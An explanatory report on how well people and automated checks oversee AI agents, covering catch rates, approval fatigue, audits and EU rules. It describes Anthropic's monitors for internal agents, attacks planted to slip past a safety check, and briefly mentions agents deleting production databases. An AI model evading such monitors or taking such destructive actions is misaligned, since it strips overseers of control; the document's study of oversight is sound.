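Companies seem more reluctant to give up human review of the changes agents make to live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey that the technology site VentureBeat ran in August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said their organisations either allow some of these changes on the strength of automated tests alone or are working towards doing so within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

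The 56% includes the 32% that already allow such changes, though only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that are still building towards allowing them. Companies can abandon a plan more easily than a working system, so the fall from 75% may not mean that they brought reviewers back.

The fall may not reflect a change of mind, because the July and August surveys had different respondents. Both groups were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. More of the August group made the final decisions on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, since the figure among those decision-makers also dropped, from 88% to 61%. Plumb doesn't claim to know the cause. If the figure returned to 75% in a third survey, that would suggest the August result was due to who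 happened to answer.

Among survey respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or model feature pass its tests and then cause a failure for customers within the previous year. This is a share of respondents, not of releases, so a company with one failure in 200 releases counts the same as a company with one in two. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, slightly more than chose any other option.

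### People who finish what the agent can't

Some agents hand a task to a person when they get stuck. Meta's personal agent, Muse, telephones American businesses to book appointments, check stock and ask for quotes. Muse can pass a request it can't complete to a trained contractor, who makes the call instead. Meta has been testing this "human concierge" with half of its employees, according to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, which draws on internal posts that Reuters obtained.

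Better reasoning wouldn't remove every obstacle. One employee reported that an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised an automated caller. A Meta vice-president said that human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time in tests, and that the AI alone did worse. Meta measured this itself, and the reported figures don't include the AI's success rate or the number of calls. The gap would overstate the human callers' advantage if they had received easier requests, and understate it if they had received only requests that Muse had already failed.

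The handover created a privacy risk because a contractor needs to know enough about the user to make the call. One employee warned that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". A Meta spokesman told Reuters that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to put protections in place before any public release.

Google had used people in a similar way. In 2019 it told *The New York Times* that a person began about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its telephone booking system, and had to intervene in 15% of the calls that the AI began. These figures imply that the AI handled about 64% of calls without help. Perplexity also used human checkers to help complete orders and prevent wrong purchases in the shopping feature it launched in 2024. Shivam notes that the company didn't disclose how often they stepped in.

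A deployer that counts only completed tasks can't tell how much of the work its agent did. If the refund agent passed its 200 weekly disputes to staff and the retailer credited the agent with every correct result, the agent would look far better at resolving disputes than it is. The retailer should record whether the agent or a member of staff finished each case.

### Research inside the AI laboratories

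AI developers have unusually capable agents and staff who know how to use them, so their own work may give an early indication of how far delegation can go. Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as the AI "leading", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

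Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still directed the AI closely in about two-thirds of the work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and people saw very little of what the agents did. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examined records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person. Whether this oversight is adequate depends on how many serious cases the automated stages miss, which can't be inferred from the number they catch. Anthropic could estimate how many they miss by having people read a random sample of unflagged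 records.

The 26% comes from Anthropic's own reading of internal records, including Slack messages. Distinguishing close direction from supervision takes judgement, and Slack messages may not represent all the work. The figure would be less credible if outsiders rated the same records and reached a very different result. They may be able to do so, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its staff.

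Work records are an alternative to asking employees how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

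OpenAI claims, according to TechRadar, that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human intervention. The other 65% includes both tasks that people helped to finish and tasks that failed, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work people did. If most interventions were brief answers to questions, the figure would be weaker evidence of the agents' limits than if people had to rescue the work.

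### Which steps people keep

People mostly decide what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of those on how to do it. The study excludes automated runs with no user present, which are a substantial share of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions across all use of the product.

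This step seems worth keeping because of the user's knowledge of the subject. Among users the model rated as novices at the task, 15% of sessions ended in a verified success, compared with 28–33% among those rated intermediate or better. The gap remained when Anthropic compared similar work of similar value. However, the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert.

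Users also seem to exercise more judgement over plans than over single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the low figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted than one command out of hundreds.

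Exceptions stay with people for a different reason. The designer of a workflow can't list every problem that may arise with a shop, a website or a customer. An employee can negotiate, use common sense or decide that the rule was wrong. Handing exceptions to people works only if the agent recognises them, and the refund agent may make its most damaging errors on requests it classifies as routine.

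Organisations require a person's final approval mainly where an error would reach customers or live systems and be hard to undo. This slows the work, because agents can produce it faster than people can check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

There is much less evidence on accountability. These studies count approvals, interruptions and steps, but don't establish who is responsible for a bad result. Governance was also near the bottom of deployers' concerns in 2025. Yet an organisation can't hand this responsibility to an agent, as Air Canada found when a tribunal made it pay for its chatbot's mistake. At the retailer, the employee who approves a payment can be responsible for it. If the agent declines requests without review, a named manager has to be responsible for those refusals,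 and she needs the authority to change the rules or switch the agent off.

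## How well do people catch an agent's errors?

An employee who approves a refund may be responsible for it, but she can prevent a mistake only if she notices it. In this section, "reliability" means how reliable the agent and its reviewers are together. It depends heavily on the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that reviewers find and correct.

Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. After review, 4% of outputs are still wrong. Suppose a better agent gets only 1% wrong, but errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them and catch only 30%. After review, 0.7% are still wrong. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the agent. Reviewers correct 60 errors per 1,000 checks in the first case and three in the second. At two minutes a check, reviewers spend about 33 minutes per corrected error in the first case and 11 hours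 in the second.

In this example, review success rises from 96% to 99.3% even though the reviewers are half as good at finding errors. Reviewers can therefore meet the minimum review success that Chatrath and colleagues' method sets for a plan while missing most errors, so a deployer also has to measure the catch rate.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits the term to Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting errors into those of omission and those of commission. An employee reviewing a refund request makes an error of omission if she misses a wrong purchase date because the agent didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she correctly decides that the refund is due, then changes her mind because the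 agent recommends refusing it.

The strength of the bias depends on the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found commission error rates of 3.9% among West Point cadets and 9.0% among members of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international panel, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they thought well of AI. People also defer to human advice. In another experiment, clinicians who received wrong advice were equally accurate whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

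Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Loss of skill develops more slowly. Bainbridge first described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. When a machine does the routine work, the operator becomes a supervisor and gets less of the practice she needs to step in when the machine fails. An employee who has spent two years only approving refunds may no longer know the rules well enough to judge a difficult dispute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that applying Bainbridge's argument to code review is only an analogy, because its evidence comes from industry and predates modern AI. Still, Scientific American reports that junior developers who rely too much on AI may struggle to understand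 and finish the code they generated with it.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI system together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Martech Zone gives the difference as a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, or a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

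According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were most promising where people outperformed the AI, and in work that involved creating content. Giving people the final decision lowered accuracy where they did worse than the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

This is a demanding standard for a deployer. The retailer's staff are right on 98% of requests and its agent on 90%, so a combination that got 97% right would count as worse than its staff alone. The retailer might still want the combination, because it would need much less labour. The experiments also predate most of today's agents. They are a good reason to doubt that adding a reviewer always helps, but the retailer can't use them to work out how many errors its own staff would catch.

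### Experiments with agents

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93% that appears in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Approval rates alone can't show how carefully people check the prompts, so Anthropic ran the largest published test of them. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

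Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the people who answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

The testers were working in an environment built for the study, so they had no data of their own to lose. An engineer guarding her company's database would probably be more careful. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check, so it has an interest in a low figure.

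Errors are harder to catch when the output looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke a requirement but passed the automated tests. Although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%).

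Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks had gone wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If relying on agents erodes programming skill, people could catch fewer defects.

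Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checks may find more errors, but some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect. The agent's code was faulty in two-thirds of the tasks, including those with visible failures. Reviewers in practice see far fewer errors and may expect them less.

People also miss errors in work that needs no special skill. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They asked 12 employees of a technology firm to use it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none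 of them reached the right answer.

In a later study by the same team, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong line on a page. A refund agent that checks the date and applies the rule looks just as methodical when it has opened the wrong customer's order as when it has opened the right one.

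For some work, it isn't clear what counts as an error. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 21 AI-written analyses of cancer data without knowing how each had been produced. The experts' scores for overall quality showed no real agreement. They differed by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of analysis being compared. Yao and colleagues work for the company behind the tools they tested, but that doesn't explain the disagreement. Where experts disagree this much, a deployer has to settle on a standard before it can measure what share of errors people catch.

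### When checking saves work

Checking saves work only if it takes less time than doing the task. Let *d* be the time a person needs to do the task from scratch, *v* the time to check the agent's output, and *f* the share of outputs she rejects and redoes. Review saves time only when

*v* + *f* × *d* < *d*

The retailer's staff take six minutes to handle a request. If they reject 6% of the agent's decisions, a check has to take less than 5.64 minutes to save time. A quick look at a draft should easily meet that limit, but a thorough check might mean reopening the order, reading the whole conversation and applying the rule again, which is most of the original job.

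Suppose a two-minute check catches 60% of errors and a five-minute check catches 90%. For the table, also assume that redone requests are handled correctly and that staff never change a correct decision to a wrong one.

| Arrangement for 1,000 requests | Staff hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | 100 | 20 |
| Two-minute check of everything | 39 | 40 |
| Five-minute check of everything | 92 | 10 |
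| Five minutes for disputes, two for simple returns | 51 | 22 |

The quick check saves 61 hours but leaves twice as many errors as staff would make alone. The slow check gives the best results but saves only eight hours. Concentrating on the 200 disputes, which contain 60 of the agent's 100 errors, brings the error rate close to the staff's own for about half the labour. The retailer would have to measure its own catch rates before relying on these figures, because catch rates could differ between disputes and simple returns.

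### Review as a limit on output

If the number of refund requests tripled, one employee reviewing them 40 hours a week would have 48 seconds for each. The retailer would have to hire more reviewers, let requests wait, or check less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can inspect before merging it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

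Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to receive a human approval without a comment.

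Total volume had tripled, so people were still reviewing more changes than before, but they didn't keep up with the increase.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and so did follow-up fixes. The lost reviews may have added little, or their absence may have let through problems that these measures miss, such as hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. They didn't measure how many errors reviewers had caught before, so they can't say how many more got through. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools.

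Human comments on public code have also declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found about half as many human comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The decline occurred in changes both with and without detectable AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as the paper suggests. Alternatively, the changes may have grown longer, or automated tools may now remove simple faults before a person looks.

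*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

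Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and they estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for that effort. Review is one of these stages, along with deciding what to build, testing it and preparing a release, and the study doesn't measure how long any of them takes. Part of the narrowing happens before anyone reviews the code. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their former level, but the number of files changed rose only to about four times. The results are consistent with review limiting output, but they would look much the same if developers were writing a lot of code they never intended to release.

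### Asking less often

The testers' catch rate fell as prompts accumulated, so one possible remedy is to show people fewer prompts. Too many prompts can also lead users to switch them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission prompts disabled, and that 62% of users had at some point disabled them or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

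But even early in a session, testers stopped only about one dangerous command in six, so removing fatigue would leave most of the problem in place. The remaining prompts should also be about decisions people can easily judge, such as whether a refund fits a rule they know.

The retailer can also make correcting a decision as easy as approving it. If approving takes one click and correcting means filling in a form with ten fields, the 2,784-person experiment suggests that staff will let more errors through.

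### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A deployer can measure its catch rate by planting known errors among real outputs, as Anthropic and Dissanayake et al. both did. The retailer might add ten wrong drafts a week to the 1,000 that staff review, and set its payment system to block payments on the planted drafts even if staff approve them. If staff caught 30 of the 50 drafts planted over five weeks, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%.

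The share of errors that staff catch affects which approvals are worth their cost. If staff catch 80% of errors, a simple return is worth checking when the payment is above $67. That threshold rises to $89 if they catch 60%, and would be about $392 at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment.

Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If they are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting many would also make errors more common, which might make staff more alert than usual.

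Feedback on missed errors may help people catch more of them. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that gain. The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

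### Showing the evidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an agent's finished task to a reviewer. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text whose claims linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took the longest with the list, at about nine minutes for each wrong answer. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were.

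The team then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

The source of the evidence matters too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that authoritative-looking descriptions written by an AI system can mislead people. If the system links a code change to the wrong issue and the programmer accepts the link, later summaries will be based on the same mistake. A refund screen should therefore show the purchase date and delivery record directly from the database beside the agent's account of them. It should also list the agent's assumptions, such as that the photograph shows the coat the customer bought.

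### Random audits

In a random audit, staff re-examine a sample of finished cases, including those that nobody reviewed. An auditor who sees the agent's decision first is prone to the same automation bias as a reviewer, so she should reach her own decision before looking at the agent's. Deciding independently takes the full six minutes per request, but it gives her regular practice at the job, which might slow the loss of skill.

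Audits work best when errors are fairly common. If 4% of decisions are still wrong after review, a sample of 100 will contain about four of them. If only 0.7% are wrong, a sample of 100 has an even chance of containing none. The retailer would then need to audit about 430 cases, which would take 43 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Audits also find errors too late to prevent them.

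### AI reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check by an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. A deployer also needs to know how often the check stops harmless work, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and a model graded the harm.

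Developers can also improve an automated check after it fails. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted attacks in records of coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Adding a person to the automated check in the experiment would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

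An AI reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent, just as repeated votes can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose an AI reviewer would normally catch 80% of the refund agent's 100 weekly errors, leaving 20. If half of the errors come from a rule that both systems misread, the reviewer misses all 50 and ten of the others, leaving 60. If staff then caught 60% of the remaining errors, 24 would be left instead of eight.

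People may still notice a different kind of problem. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents at an X-ray facility. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors, partly because other agents found many of them. But in one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted from one type of structure towards another. This led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they collected data.

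AI review doesn't clearly relieve human reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the claim that it removes the difficulty of reviewing a growing volume of code. The interviews suggested that people may adopt AI review because the volume is growing, which would hide any benefit in a simple comparison. He et al. add that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. The retailer could run its own test by giving the AI reviewer and staff the same planted errors and checking which ones both miss.

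## What do laws and official guidance require?

A retailer is mostly free to decide how closely its staff check refunds. For some other decisions, the law requires that a person be able to step in, or forbids a machine from deciding alone. Screening job applicants with an agent is the clearest example. In this section, "reliability" means the combined reliability of the agent and its reviewers, except where a rule concerns the system alone.

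### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring but not refunds.

Article 14 covers the design of a high-risk system, which is the provider's job. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An employer that builds its own screening agent on a purchased model could therefore be both provider and deployer.

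People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. The text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, does not define this as catching a certain share of errors. It lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
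- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A stop button alone may not be enough for an agent. If a recruiter stops an agent halfway through sending 800 rejections, she also needs to know which applicants have already received theirs.

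A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Any input data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a system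 listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The deployer may organise its own staff, and the article sets no minimum time per case or number of reviewers.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

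The rules apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer that installs a screening agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. That could depend on whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change. The Commission is responsible for issuing guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

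Every deployer in the EU, including a retailer with an AI refund agent, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since July 2026, the law has stated that deployers need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Decisions made by machines alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human intervene.

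The law's preamble gives two examples of such decisions: online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a $30 refund probably isn't significant enough to count.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This can be true even when a bank employee makes the final decision, if she nearly always follows the score.

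Article 22 could still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a Commission proposal to move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposed wording would let an organisation use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), does not mention Article 22 among the position's GDPR changes, but it may not be complete. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position and must then negotiate with the Council. The existing Article 22 applies until they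 agree.

In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer can't comply by proving that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its managers. Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a check therefore no longer settles who decides, but it can still help the employer decide how much time a manager should spend on each case. The ban covers only firing, so it does not by itself prevent an agent from rejecting applicants.

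### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case of the bereaved traveller, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to trust one page over another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

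Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs, which is probably too strong. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent might have paid or refused the refund itself. Still, a deployer would find it hard to argue that the reasoning doesn't apply, since an agent that acts for a company looks even more like part of the company than a chatbot that answers questions. Because the test was reasonable care, a deployer's records of how it tested and monitored its agent could matter in court.

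The supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday, which supplies employers with screening software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and had been rejected every time. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. In these preliminary rulings, the court did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

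Neither case involved a destructive action by an agent, such as the database deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS. Responsibility for losses like those may depend largely on the deployer's contracts with its suppliers.

### Guidance for agents

Singapore's government launched a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, set checkpoints where a person must give approval, test and monitor the agent, and give its users information and training. Organisations remain responsible for what their agents do, even if they don't follow the framework.

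In the United States, NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on the security of agents. The request imposes no duties. One question was about harm from models that nobody has attacked or tampered with.

Five of the Princeton researchers addressed that question in their submission of 9 March 2026, which they signed in their own names. They argue that unreliable behaviour is itself a security weakness. If an agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, the company is not enforcing its own rules and may be legally exposed. The submission relies on the early version of their study, which covered 14 models.

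As in their study, they advise deployers to set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves testing. They also advise repeating the tests at regular intervals, and setting higher minimums for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. They want an incident-reporting system like aviation's. They want NIST to provide standard test procedures, checks on the quality of benchmarks, and guidance on how much reliability each kind of use requires.

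### No required success rate

None of these rules and guidelines sets a numerical level of reliability. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions. The figure of at least 99.9% for high-stakes autonomous work is the Princeton researchers' own estimate. Aviation, by contrast, has targets for how often catastrophic failures may happen.

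A legal minimum for accuracy would be hard to apply. Recruiters may disagree about which applicants deserve an interview, so a screening agent's accuracy depends on whose judgement counts as correct. An average can also hide discrimination. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and an agent is right about 60% of them and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but it makes mistakes eight times as often with the minority. A deployer has to set its own target, and should be able to explain why it chose that figure and how it treated each group.

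### Screening job applicants

An employer in the EU receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its agent scores them all and recommends rejecting 800. The table shows how Article 22 might apply to three ways of organising the work.

| What the recruiter does | Time spent on the 800 | Solely automated rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the 200 that the agent favours | None | Yes |
| Looks at each score for ten seconds and confirms | 2.2 hours | Probably |
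| Reads each application for three minutes and can overturn the result | 40 hours | Probably not |

In the first arrangement, nobody has considered the 800 people who were turned down, even though a recruiter chooses whom to hire, so the employer would need one of the exceptions. Consent is doubtful because applicants may fear being rejected if they refuse. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated sifting might be necessary when a job attracts tens of thousands of applications, but that argument is weaker for 1,000. Even with an exception, a rejected applicant could ask for a person to review the decision.

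From December 2027, the AI Act would also require the employer to keep the logs, tell applicants about the system, and give the recruiter training and the authority to overrule the agent. If monitoring suggested that the agent was rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men, the employer would probably have to suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities.

The employer must also choose what triggers the review. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the process always stops for a person, from escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it needs help. A checkpoint before every rejection suits a decision that the law reserves for people. With escalation, an agent that wrongly treats a rejection as routine would never send it to the recruiter.

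### Can a required reviewer become a rubber stamp?

A human reviewer may simply approve the machine's decision. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the recruiter is no more attentive than those testers, the employer pays for 40 hours of review that helps few applicants, and can still claim that a person decided.

The AI Act only partly addresses automation bias. It requires AI systems to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for giving little emphasis to what overseers must do to make oversight meaningful. Article 26 of the adopted law requires overseers to have competence and authority, but it does not require the deployer to measure how many errors they catch.

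The two-person rule for biometric matches is stronger, but the law doesn't extend it to recruitment. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. The gain will be smaller if both tend to miss the same ones.

The GDPR gives a more direct answer, because a decision with only token review still counts as automated, but it is difficult to prove what happened. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion platform that the Commission hosts, distinguishes a record that oversight took place from evidence of what it involved. A log might show that the recruiter clicked "reject" at 10:14 without showing whether she had opened the application. For more evidence, the employer could also save what was on her screen, including the score, and the model version.

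The number of decisions she overturns is, by itself, weak evidence of effective oversight. If she reverses eight of the 800 rejections, she may have caught every mistake, or she may have missed 32 out of 40. The employer could check by adding invented applications that clearly meet the requirements but are marked as rejected by the agent. No rule described here requires such a test, but it would be better evidence than a record that she clicked through all 800 rejections.

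Catching errors isn't the only reason to require a person. A rejected applicant can put his case to someone with the power to change the result. Safin and Balta also cite research in which people considered decisions made by AI alone less fair than those made jointly with a person. But if the recruiter only confirms the AI's scores, the process will seem fairer to applicants than it is.
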